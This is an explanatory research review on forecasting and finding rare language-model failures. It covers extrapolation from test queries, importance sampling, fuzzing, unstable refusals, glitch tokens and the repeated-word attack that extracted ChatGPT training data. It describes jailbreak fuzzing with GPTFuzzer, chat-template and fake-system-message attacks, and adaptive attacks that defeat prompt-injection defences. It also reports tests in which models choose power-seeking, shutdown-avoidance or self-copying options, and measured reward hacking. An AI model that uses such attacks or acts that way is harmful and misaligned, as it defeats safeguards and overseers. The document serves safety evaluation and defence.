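Jones and colleagues tested the method on two groups of behaviours. The first was giving out dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological subjects. For each subject, another model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw the information out. The team mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because they could calculate this from the model's token probabilities without repeated sampling. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 for some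 forecasts.

For comparison, the team used the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries and extrapolates from it. The table gives the average error for the first group of behaviours in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What was forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Bell curve through all scores |
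|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. But 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large misses must account for much of the average. For safety, forecasting too low is worse than forecasting too high. The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, and the bell curve's in 72%.

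The bell curve, which extrapolates from how the model handles typical queries, did worse on all three measures. The useful information was in the few queries that came closest to failing.

Over many queries, the chance of at least one failure can be high even when each query is unlikely to cause one. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

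In the second group of tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The team varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and forecast the highest probability of choosing the bad option. The average error was 0.06 powers of ten, against 0.12 for the bell curve. It rose to 0.19 on questions where no system prompt in the test had made the bad option the likelier choice, the questions where a developer would need a forecast. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does when it can act.

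A smaller experiment came closer to real use. The team sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each answer contained the key word anywhere. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three times out of four.

All of these forecasts extend to at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test contained. Forecasting from a thousand test queries to a billion in deployment requires a millionfold extrapolation, and nobody has checked a forecast over that range.

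### Why forecasts come out too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum found that random sampling is one source of the method's errors and usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but some tests happen to include a one-in-10,000 query. On a logarithmic scale, the top scores are on average rarer than the method assumes. The fitted line therefore overstates how fast risk grows with the number of queries.

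The other errors depend on the model and the queries. If the true curve bends, a straight-line forecast will be too high or too low. A more dangerous error occurs when deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test missed, which makes the forecast too low.

Suppose one query in 50,000 is of an unusual kind that makes the invented developer's model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such queries. Its ten highest scores may then lie on a perfectly straight line, and the developer, with no warning from the test, will forecast a highest failure probability of 6.5% for a million queries. Those million queries would include about twenty of the unusual kind, each with a 50% chance of making the model fail.

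*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of the same paper, said that forecasts are usually too high and that this errs on the side of safety. A test on real prompts in the later version makes this less reassuring. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured how likely each was to make a model begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

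One proposal is to train the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. During training, the method repeatedly splits a set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, then adjusts the model to reduce the error in forecasting deployment failures from the test set. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely.

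The method needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by becoming less safe. In a trial without a safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Training also requires examples of the rare queries, and the researchers tested only the kinds of query they had trained on. The method may help with a known rare danger, but there is no evidence yet that it helps with unforeseen ones.

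### Making rare failures easier to count

Another approach is to measure the rare probability more efficiently, which reduces the need for extrapolation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They alter a model's internal activity to make a copy that often gives harmful answers. They sample from the copy and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to write it. If the copy answers harmfully 20% of the time, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to write each of those answers, the estimate for the original is 20% divided by 10,000, or 0.002%.

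On five small open models, this needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results of plain sampling. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. Plain sampling is itself imprecise at such low rates, since ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples are consistent with any true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Testers can also use an unsafe copy of a model to estimate how often the original would comply with a harmful request. They blend the two models' predictions at each token, measure how often various blends comply, and extend the trend to the original alone. With Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this needed up to 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling to identify which requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. The trend was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but this is an observation about one model and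 may not hold for others.

Both techniques require access to the model's internals and work best when the copy fails in the same ways as the original. If the original's rare failures are of a kind the copy seldom produces, a limited number of samples will probably miss them and the estimate will be too low.

The randomness can also be in the prompt rather than the answer. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often three very small models would rank a particular token first when given random prompts. The true rates were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling, which here meant favouring prompts likely to produce the token, did better than extrapolating from the models' activity on ordinary prompts, and both did better than plain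 sampling.

OpenAI has tried counting failures directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next answer, and used another model to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, for a form of reward hacking called "calculator hacking", was 21 times too low. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

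For these fairly common failures, assuming that the new model would behave like the old one worked about as well overall as the simulation. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation beat that assumption in 8 of 11 categories. The study set its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about three in 100,000 conversations. For anything much rarer, developers still need extrapolation or a deliberate search.

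### One kind of failure on one smooth tail

The extrapolations all work only if the common and rare failures are of the same kind and lie on one smooth tail, so that the observed part of the curve continues into the part nobody has seen.

The method can forecast only the behaviour that was measured. In the tests by Jones and colleagues, every score measured the chance of the same unwanted behaviour, defined in advance. A developer could use the method to forecast how likely the most goblin-prone query in a billion is to produce a goblin, but that forecast wouldn't show whether the same model will reveal dangerous instructions. To link the two behaviours, the developer would need separate evidence that they share a cause or at least rise and fall together.

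Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions, none of them meant to trick the model being tested. For one question, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B from about one in eight million to 28%. The score for one wording is therefore poor evidence about other wordings of the same question.

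Many questions together are more informative. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same question probably appeared in both groups. That would have made the test easier, because few rewordings in the second group would have differed much from those in the first.

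Smoothness also depends on the mix of prompts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied why the average success of repeated attempts often follows a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. For any single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks much faster than a power law. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, only 0.2% of runs of nine attempts fail completely. If the chance of success instead varies evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts, an average of 10% of prompts are still unbroken after nine attempts, and 1% after 99.

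The slow, regular curve comes from prompts with very low success rates. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law requires those low rates to be distributed in a particular way. For one model, Llama 3 8B, no group of prompts had such low rates, and its results did not follow the power law. The trend therefore depends partly on which prompts were chosen, and a different set could fail to show it.

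### Why an attacker's search breaks the forecast

A forecast for 100,000 queries assumes that they are drawn at random from the same source as the test queries. An attacker instead uses each answer to choose the next query, for example by rewording a prompt that the model nearly complied with. A thousand queries chosen this way can find failures that a billion random ones would miss.

The image example shows how large the difference can be. The nearest error was 0.23 away, but only in one particular direction. Random noise of length 1, more than four times that distance, would almost never cross the boundary, because it is spread across 150,528 dimensions. Crossing would be a 90-standard-deviation event. How often a random user hits an error depends on how much of the surrounding space consists of errors, but an attacker needs only one error within reach and a way to work out its direction.

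Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, therefore treat the probability of a rare failure as a property of the model and the source of prompts together. They estimated how often random prompts made twelve models produce extremely long answers, and for ten of the models also how often the answers became repetitive. The estimates varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates for real users. They also note that searching for failures can find extreme cases but does not show how often those cases would occur by chance.

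Even a slight change in the source of queries can matter. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two sources can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. In the password game, when they forecast from only the mildest family of prompts and the deployment set contained the others, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Wu and Hilton give jailbreaks as an example of a deliberate change in inputs that can make very rare failures much more likely.

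Jones and colleagues tested misuse only by adversaries who do not adapt, and they did not study changes in the source of queries. They also point out that people who search for failures can find ones too rare ever to occur in normal use, and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

A developer can still make a forecast about attackers by treating a whole attack method as the source of attempts. If an automated tool generates each attempt in the same way, its attempts are random draws, and a few hundred can support a forecast for many thousands more. The forecast applies only to that tool and doesn't hold for an attacker with a better one.

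## Experiments that vary the inputs to language models

Experiments could test whether small failures predict exploitable ones by changing a model's inputs many times, recording both harmless oddities and dangerous answers, and checking whether the two occur together. Forecasting only one kind of failure does not test this. Researchers have adapted software fuzzing to neural networks since at least 2018, but their experiments usually count only one kind of failure.

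### Fuzzing without crashes

A modern software fuzzer keeps a collection of inputs, alters one at random and runs the program on it. If the program crashes, the fuzzer reports the input. If the input makes the program run code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection and alters it further. A neural network rarely crashes, and it runs much the same lines of code whatever the input, because its behaviour depends on numbers learned in training. Crashes and code coverage therefore give a fuzzer little guidance when it tests a neural network.

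*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) replaced code coverage with a measure of the network's internal activity. Each input produces a set of activations, the values of the network's artificial neurons. The fuzzer kept an input if its activations were far enough from all earlier ones. The oracles checked for failures that a computer can recognise without judgement.

One experiment tested whether a fuzzer could find a numerical error in a classifier of handwritten digits that deliberately used unsafe arithmetic. The classifier still labelled 98% of its validation images correctly, and no image in the dataset triggered an error. The fuzzer found an input that triggered one in each of ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

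Another oracle was disagreement between two copies of a digit classifier, one of which stored its numbers less precisely. Although the copies agreed on all 10,000 test images, the fuzzer found a similar image on which they disagreed for about 70% of the images it started from.

The last experiment used a small language model trained on Shakespeare and counted two kinds of failure: repeating a word too many times in a row, and producing any of ten blacklisted words. In 24 hours, both the fuzzer and a random search made the model repeat itself. The fuzzer also made it produce six of the blacklisted words, while the random search produced only one. Odena and Goodfellow did not report whether inputs that caused repetition were more likely to produce blacklisted words, which someone would need to know to use repetition as a warning sign.

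### Does internal activity point to errors?

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen level. If the tests together activate 600 of 1,000 neurons above that level, coverage is 60%. The idea was that neurons that no test had activated might hide errors, just as code that no test has run might hide bugs.

It was never clear how much coverage was enough. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, 10,000 images of digits covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three networks. Odena and Goodfellow cite other work in which 25 random images covered nearly all the neurons in a digit classifier.

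In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) checked whether higher neuron coverage finds more errors. They generated 2,095 test sets containing over 200,000 images for eight networks that read digits, labelled photographs or predicted steering angles for a car. They altered the images to cause errors while raising coverage by varying amounts, then measured how often the networks got the altered images wrong. Of 64 correlations between coverage and this error rate, only two were strong and positive, while 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

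Yan and colleagues found that tests designed to raise coverage exposed fewer defects than tests that followed the network's gradient, the direction in which its error grows fastest. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated this result.

Newer measures have problems too. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a measure based on how widely neurons' values spread and how they vary together. Adding a test can lower this score. Ignoring such tests prevents this, but the score then depends on the order of testing, varying by up to 10% in their experiments. They also note that researchers have no definitive ground truth for comparing coverage measures. Most of this work concerns image networks, so language models may still have useful internal warning signs, but neuron coverage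 is a poor candidate.

### Judging a language model's answers

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied fuzzing to jailbreaks. The tool starts with jailbreak texts written by people and has a language model rewrite them. It tries each new version with a harmful question and keeps the versions that work. Someone or something has to judge whether each answer is harmful, which is harder for a computer than recognising a repeated word.

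GPTFuzzer sorts the answers into four types. In a full refusal, the model declines. In a partial refusal, it adopts the role or tone the prompt asks for but withholds the harmful content. In partial compliance, it gives the harmful content with warnings, and in full compliance, it gives the content without warnings. GPTFuzzer counts only partial and full compliance as failures.

If the fuzzer treats partial refusals like full ones, it can still search sensibly for jailbreaks, but it discards the evidence needed to test whether small failures predict them. A partial refusal is the closest equivalent to a harmless crash, because the model has partly followed the jailbreak without doing damage.

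Yu and colleagues built their oracle by labelling 7,700 answers by hand and training a small classifier on 80% of them. They used the other 1,540 to compare the classifier with four alternatives.

| Judge | Accuracy | Jailbroken answers caught | Other answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching common refusal phrases | 71% | 34% | 9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 68% | 13% | 3% |
| ChatGPT | 88% | 88% | 12% |
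| GPT-4 | 92% | 92% | 8% |
| Trained classifier | 96% | 94% | 3% |

The choice of judge can therefore change a result completely. Even the best judge would raise mostly false alarms if failures were rare. More than a third of the answers in this comparison were jailbroken, but if only 1% had been, about a quarter of the answers the trained classifier flagged would have been jailbroken.

Tracing a failure is also harder in a language model than in other software, where a developer can follow a crash to a line of code, change the line and run the input again. Yu and colleagues describe a jailbreak text that worked on one version of ChatGPT and failed on the next until they added more text at the beginning. With no faulty line to inspect, it is hard to tell whether the update blocked the known text but left the underlying weakness in place, or whether the longer text exploited a different weakness.

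One of their experiments is relevant to prediction. For 46 of 100 harmful questions, none of the 77 human-written texts got a harmful answer from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The fuzzer then had up to 500 queries for each of these questions. When it started from the five texts that had worked best on other questions, it got harmful answers to all 46, using fewer than 23 queries per question on average. When it started from the 47 texts that had never worked on this model, it still succeeded on 21.

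A text's past success thus predicted its future usefulness well, but a text that had always failed was not harmless. However, this result only links one serious failure to another, and does not show whether milder anomalies predict serious failures.

### Changes in layout

Trivial changes to a prompt's layout, such as its spacing or punctuation, can change how well a model performs. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports differences of up to 76 percentage points in the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B when only the format changed. The experiments measured performance on ordinary tasks, not safety.

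A prompt's format can also affect safety. Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed template, with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a malicious user can depart from the template that the model has to follow. They exploited this to get unsafe answers from eight models.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a related weakness in StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in the data it processes. Most of the team's attacks imitated messages from the system, and they succeeded in every case the team tried.

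These attacks use layout to cause the failure. They don't show that a model which often breaks a requested format is also more likely to give harmful answers. Testing that would require measuring both on the same models. Sclar and colleagues measured sensitivity to layout but not safety, and Jiang and colleagues measured unsafe answers without checking whether harmless format errors had come first. A shared cause is plausible, since a model relies on layout to identify the source of its instructions, but neither experiment establishes one.

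### Refusals that change from one try to the next

An inconsistent refusal is a more promising warning sign, because some of the answers may be harmful. Within each of the four models that Larsen tested, requests with less stable answers tended to get more compliance. The rank correlation between stability and compliance ranged from −0.47 to −0.70, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

Much of this result follows from the arithmetic, because Larsen calculated both numbers from the same twenty answers, and a model that usually refuses a request but occasionally complies is inconsistent by definition. A more convincing test would measure wavering between refusals and partial answers in one batch of answers, then check whether it predicted full compliance in another.

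Across whole models, however, steadier refusals did not always go with less compliance. Gemma 3 12B's labels changed on 18% of requests, the lowest rate of the four models, but about 7% of its answers complied fully. For Qwen 3 8B, the figures were 28% and about 1%. Similarly, compliance was lowest at the highest temperature, where labels changed most often. Larsen suggests that answers at that temperature may have become too incoherent to be harmful. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but ranking Gemma and Qwen for safety by the stability of their refusals would have put them in the wrong order.

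Inconsistency still helps someone who keeps asking. For each combination of request and model where the model had complied at least once in twenty tries, Larsen calculated how many tries it would take on average to get the first compliant answer. The median was two. But these were only 454 of the 3,504 combinations, or 13%, and they exclude most requests that a model would answer only once in hundreds of tries.

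Some of the measured instability came from the two AI judges, which agreed on 89% of about 35,000 answers. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same answer five times at temperature zero, but one judge labelled the identical answers inconsistently for nine of those requests. The definition of failure mattered more. On average, the label changed for 25% of requests when Larsen treated partial answers as a separate category, 18% when partial answers counted as compliance, and 11% when they counted as refusals.

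### Refusals that change with tense and language

In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested larger models by changing the wording of prompts instead of repeating the same prompt. They took 60 harmful requests, mostly based on crimes familiar in West Africa, and wrote each in four time frames in both English and Hausa. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each responded to all 480 prompts. The table shows the share of safe responses for three of the time frames in English.

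| Model | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 16.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7% | 8.3% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40.0% | 15.0% | 56.7% |

The present-tense results correctly predicted how the models would rank in the past tense, but greatly underestimated how often each would fail. In the past tense, GPT-5.1's lead over Gemini 3 Pro shrank from 35 percentage points to about 8, and its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 was one answer out of 60. Some of the past-tense answers may be less useful to a criminal, since a question about how people used to do something can be a genuine request for history, but Said and Sani argue that the potential for misuse is the same.

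Changing the language had no consistent effect. Across all four time frames, switching from English to Hausa cut GPT-5.1's share of safe answers from 45% to 31% but raised Claude's from 37% to 45%. Gemini's changed little, from 25% to 28%. A tester who assumed from GPT-5.1's results that Claude would also give fewer safe answers in Hausa would have been wrong.

All three models gave unsafe answers to the same 200 of the 480 prompts (42%). If the models had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been about 27%. A prompt that gets an unsafe answer from one model is therefore more likely than average to get one from the others, perhaps because the models share a weakness or because some requests look less harmful than others.

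Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers, and it agreed with human experts on 234 of the 270 they checked (87%). In 26 of the 36 disagreements, it rated the answer as safe and the experts considered it harmful. It may also have been too lenient on other Gemini models. In a smaller check, it rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers as safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% as safe. Errors of this size can't explain the collapse in the past tense, but they are as large as some of the differences between languages. With only one answer per prompt, some individual changes will also be due to chance.

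### Needless refusals and odd outputs

Refusing harmless requests, by contrast, seems to predict fewer exploitable failures. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested more than two dozen models on harmless requests that sounded harmful and some that were harmful. Models that refused more of the harmless requests also tended to refuse more of the harmful ones, with a rank correlation close to 0.9.

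A developer who sees many needless refusals should therefore expect fewer harmful answers, at least on a fixed test. If a log counted both failures together, a rise in the total could mean that the model had become either more or less cautious.

It is harder to tell whether odd outputs, such as strange words and sudden repetition, predict vulnerability. Researchers could test this by counting such outputs on ordinary prompts across many models and measuring how often the same set of attacks succeeds on each model. The fuzzing and refusal experiments of Odena and Goodfellow, Yu and colleagues, Larsen, and Said and Sani do not include this comparison, so they don't show whether something like GPT-5.1's goblins should be treated as a security warning.

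### Do failures cluster?

If dangerous failures lie close together, finding one should help a tester find others. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) looked for such clusters by mapping prompts into 625 cells according to how indirectly each made its request and how much authority it claimed. An automated search used 15,000 queries per model to look for prompts that produced harmful answers, and in each cell it kept the one that drew the most harmful answer. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a failure.

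For Llama-3-8B, the search filled 394 cells, of which 370 (94%) were failures. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, failed in 146 of 227 cells (64%), and its failures formed patches mixed with safe areas. GPT-5-Mini had no failures in 452 cells.

Munshi and colleagues conclude that failures form extended regions instead of isolated points. The Llama map is weak evidence for this because 94% of its cells fail, and at that rate almost any arrangement looks like one connected region. GPT-OSS-20B is a better test. Small changes in a prompt could switch that model between safe and unsafe answers, so a failure in one cell did not reliably predict a failure in the next.

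The maps also depend on the search method. When the team instead used an existing attack method on GPT-OSS-20B, that method filled 395 cells but found failures in only 73 of them (18%). Because the search keeps the worst prompt in each cell, these percentages don't measure how often an ordinary prompt would fail.

GPT-5-Mini's average score was 0.47, just below the threshold for failure, but no search method got it above 0.50. The settings suggest that this pattern comes from how the score was calculated, not from hundreds of near misses. The final score appears to give equal weight to the judges' yes-or-no votes and their numerical ratings. If so, an answer that both judges voted safe could not score above 0.5, whatever their numerical ratings.

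To see whether models share weak spots, the team mapped five more models, with 3,000 queries each. They measured the overlap between each pair of maps as the number of cells in both divided by the number in either. The overlap ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 and was highest for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Maps of this size filled at random would overlap by only 0.1 to 0.2. However, the same search method will tend to reach the same cells on every model, so some of the overlap probably comes from the search.

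Yu and colleagues found more direct evidence that models share weaknesses. Jailbreak texts that GPTFuzzer developed on other models also worked on three commercial chatbots, with success rates of 61% on Bard, 90% on Claude 2 and 95% on PaLM 2.

Munshi and colleagues also tried protecting Llama-3-8B with three defences that filter or rewrite prompts. With the most effective one, 27% of the cells that had failed before still failed. The rest had become safe, or the search no longer reached them. With the other two defences, 70% and 77% still failed.

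They argue that no defence of this type can remove the failures completely if it changes prompts smoothly and leaves safe ones alone. The harm score after the defence must be at least 0.5 − LKd, where d is the prompt's distance from the nearest safe one, and L and K measure how sharply the harm score and the defence can change. They found no violations of this limit. But they estimated L at 6.75 and K at 13 or more, which puts the limit below zero for any prompt more than about 0.006 from a safe one. Harm scores can't be negative, so nearly all prompts would meet the limit whatever the defence did.

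### Attackers who adapt

Few failures on a fixed test are weak evidence that a defence will withstand attacks adapted to it. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, gradient methods, human testers, or an attacking model that learned from its successes. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

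Several of the tests used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles office messages and travel bookings while exposed to hidden instructions meant to divert it. Two defences that mark or repeat text in the prompt to keep the model on the user's task let through as few as 1% of the benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist such instructions, let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. The best of four filters let through 71% of the adaptive attacks.

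People did even better than the automated attacks. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On a subset of cases that both attempted, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

Part of the difference comes from the number of attempts, because the adaptive attackers also had more of them. In the attacks that used a learning model, each case got 32 sessions of five tries, or 160 tries in total. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 80% of the time. The distinction between adapting and trying more often hardly matters to a developer, since a real attacker can do both.

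Nearly all the defences failed, so we can't tell from these results whether those with slightly more failures on fixed tests were also slightly weaker. The results do show that a near-zero failure rate on those tests doesn't distinguish strong defences from weak ones.

The automated scoring was unreliable here too. In one case, the attacking model raised its score against StruQ by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the attacks by hand.

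Small failures were very useful to the attacker, however. One of the defences, Data Sentinel, checks whether incoming text distracts a model from a simple task. The attacking model had almost no success against it at first. Midway through training, it found a few inputs that partly worked, and it quickly refined them into a successful attack. Those partial failures were true precursors, because the attacker built the final attack from them. A developer who recorded only completed attacks would have had no warning before the first one succeeded.

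## How publicly known exploits were discovered

The researchers who broke Data Sentinel were already looking for an exploit, so they could recognise a partial failure as progress. Someone who sees a strange output in ordinary use has much less information for judging whether it can be exploited. In some documented cases, people noticed odd behaviour weeks or years before anyone showed how an attacker could use it. In others, the behaviour had an ordinary cause and no known security consequence.

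### A repeated word and leaked training data

When users asked the 2023 version of ChatGPT to keep repeating a word, it sometimes began producing unrelated text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) that they discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023. At first they did not realise that some of the text came word for word from the model's training data. Several other researchers independently found the same behaviour in early August and also did not recognise the training data.

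Models can memorise passages of their training data, which is a privacy problem if the passages contain personal details. To check whether ChatGPT's outputs contained memorised text, researchers merged several public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte dataset and searched it for those outputs. With about $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than ten thousand examples of training data, and they estimated that more queries could extract over ten times as many. They told OpenAI on 30 August, 50 days after the discovery, and gave it 90 days to fix the problem before publishing.

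Under earlier extraction methods, ChatGPT had appeared 50 times more private than any previous model, but the new attack made it release training data 150 times as often as those methods had. Nasr and colleagues suggest that training ChatGPT to behave like an assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it, and that the drift returned the model to its earlier way of writing. A forecast based on the low leak rate in earlier tests would have failed, because those tests did not include the kind of prompt the attack used.

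Nasr and colleagues also concluded that existing attacks had worked much better than anyone had been able to verify. An earlier study of GPT-2 had confirmed only about 600 memorised sequences, partly because people had to check the outputs by hand with web searches. The team used that study's method on nine open models with public training data, but checked the outputs automatically, counting one as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row matched the training data. In a billion tokens of output from each model, they found between 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorised sequences.

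Even with a good oracle, a short test could rank two models wrongly. In the first billion tokens of output, Pythia 1.4B released 811,384 different sequences, while the larger GPT-Neo 6B released 591,475. The order reversed with far more output, because Pythia ran out of new sequences sooner.

The repeated-word oddity has since become a routine test. Garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses, checks for it. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b passed 254 of 256 attempts. The check detects whether the model drifts from repeating the word, so the two failures do not establish that it leaked training data.

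### Why repetition derails a model

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2025) gave the first detailed explanation of the drift. It traced the drift to attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens as it processes each new one.

Models tend to give the first token of a text far more attention than its meaning justifies. Researchers call such a token an attention sink and think it helps the model write fluently. In the models that Yona and colleagues examined, a sink forms in three steps.

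1. The first attention layer marks the token at the start of the text.
2. In a later layer, a neuron responds to the mark by adding very large values to the model's internal representation of that token.
3. Those large values attract attention in the layers that follow.

A long run of one word disrupts the first step. For each token, the attention layer computes a weighted average over the text so far. If 990 copies of a word follow ten other tokens and every token gets equal weight, the ten other tokens contribute only 1% of the average. The result is almost the same as if the word stood alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues proved that the remaining difference approaches zero as the number of copies grows. The layer therefore marks the copies as if each came first, so they become sinks too, and the model's output goes wrong.

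To test this account, the researchers switched off the neurons involved, and the abnormally large values shrank on both the first token and the repeated ones. They also found that some sequences without exact repetition caused the same drift, so a filter that blocked only repeated words would not fix the flaw. They report that a patch targeting the mechanism stopped the drift in both cases without harming performance on other tasks.

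This is strong evidence about the drift, but it only partly explains the leak. The experiments used open models from the LLaMA and Mistral families, and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect ChatGPT in the same way. The leak also depended on ChatGPT having memorised the text, which is a separate flaw. The nine open models output memorised text without repeated words in the prompt. Repairing the drift blocks one way of extracting the text but does not remove it from the model.

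### Glitch tokens

While testing a method for generating prompts, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) grouped tokens by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. The same few strange strings kept turning up near the centres of the groups. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat one of these strings, "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), dates the work to January 2023.

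Other strings made an older GPT-3 model respond with evasions or insults. The pair then tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, found 374 that caused abnormal responses, and classed about 133 of those as "truly weird". OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, but the older model still responded abnormally.

This happens because a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gets its vocabulary from one body of text, and the model then trains on another. A username that appears thousands of times in the first may get its own token but hardly appear in the second. The model then rarely encounters that token in training, so it never learns a useful embedding for it.

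Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, provide good evidence for this explanation. They searched many models for tokens of this kind and checked the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data, and 200 of the 999 tokens checked were under-trained, compared with 67 of 999 for the largest GPT-2 model. In GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, only 10 of 993 were under-trained.

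Their search also shows that a signal inside a model can predict odd behaviour. In the open model OLMo, they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens and found 191 that the model could hardly be made to produce. The 993 tokens that looked most suspicious from the model's weights included 175 of them. Checking only this 2% of the vocabulary would therefore have found 92% of the odd tokens, and 18% of the tokens checked would have been odd, compared with 0.4% of all eligible tokens. The signal predicted anomalies, but the search did not establish whether any of the tokens would help an attacker.

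Land and Bartolo warned that such tokens could "potentially" help people get round a model's guardrails. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which describes a later automated search, says these tokens can sometimes get past content filters. There seems to be no public case of anyone using a glitch token in an attack comparable to the ChatGPT data leak.

These tokens still occur. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of them in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In one of its examples, a model asked about an icon library described a fort-building game instead, and adding a single space in the library's name corrected the answer.

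How common glitch tokens are depends on the definition. Tang and colleagues include any token that a model fails to repeat, spell or count the letters in. That definition covers 22,026 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, or 17% of its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo's stricter test confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Most tokens in the larger group probably reflect spelling or counting failures that no attacker would care about.

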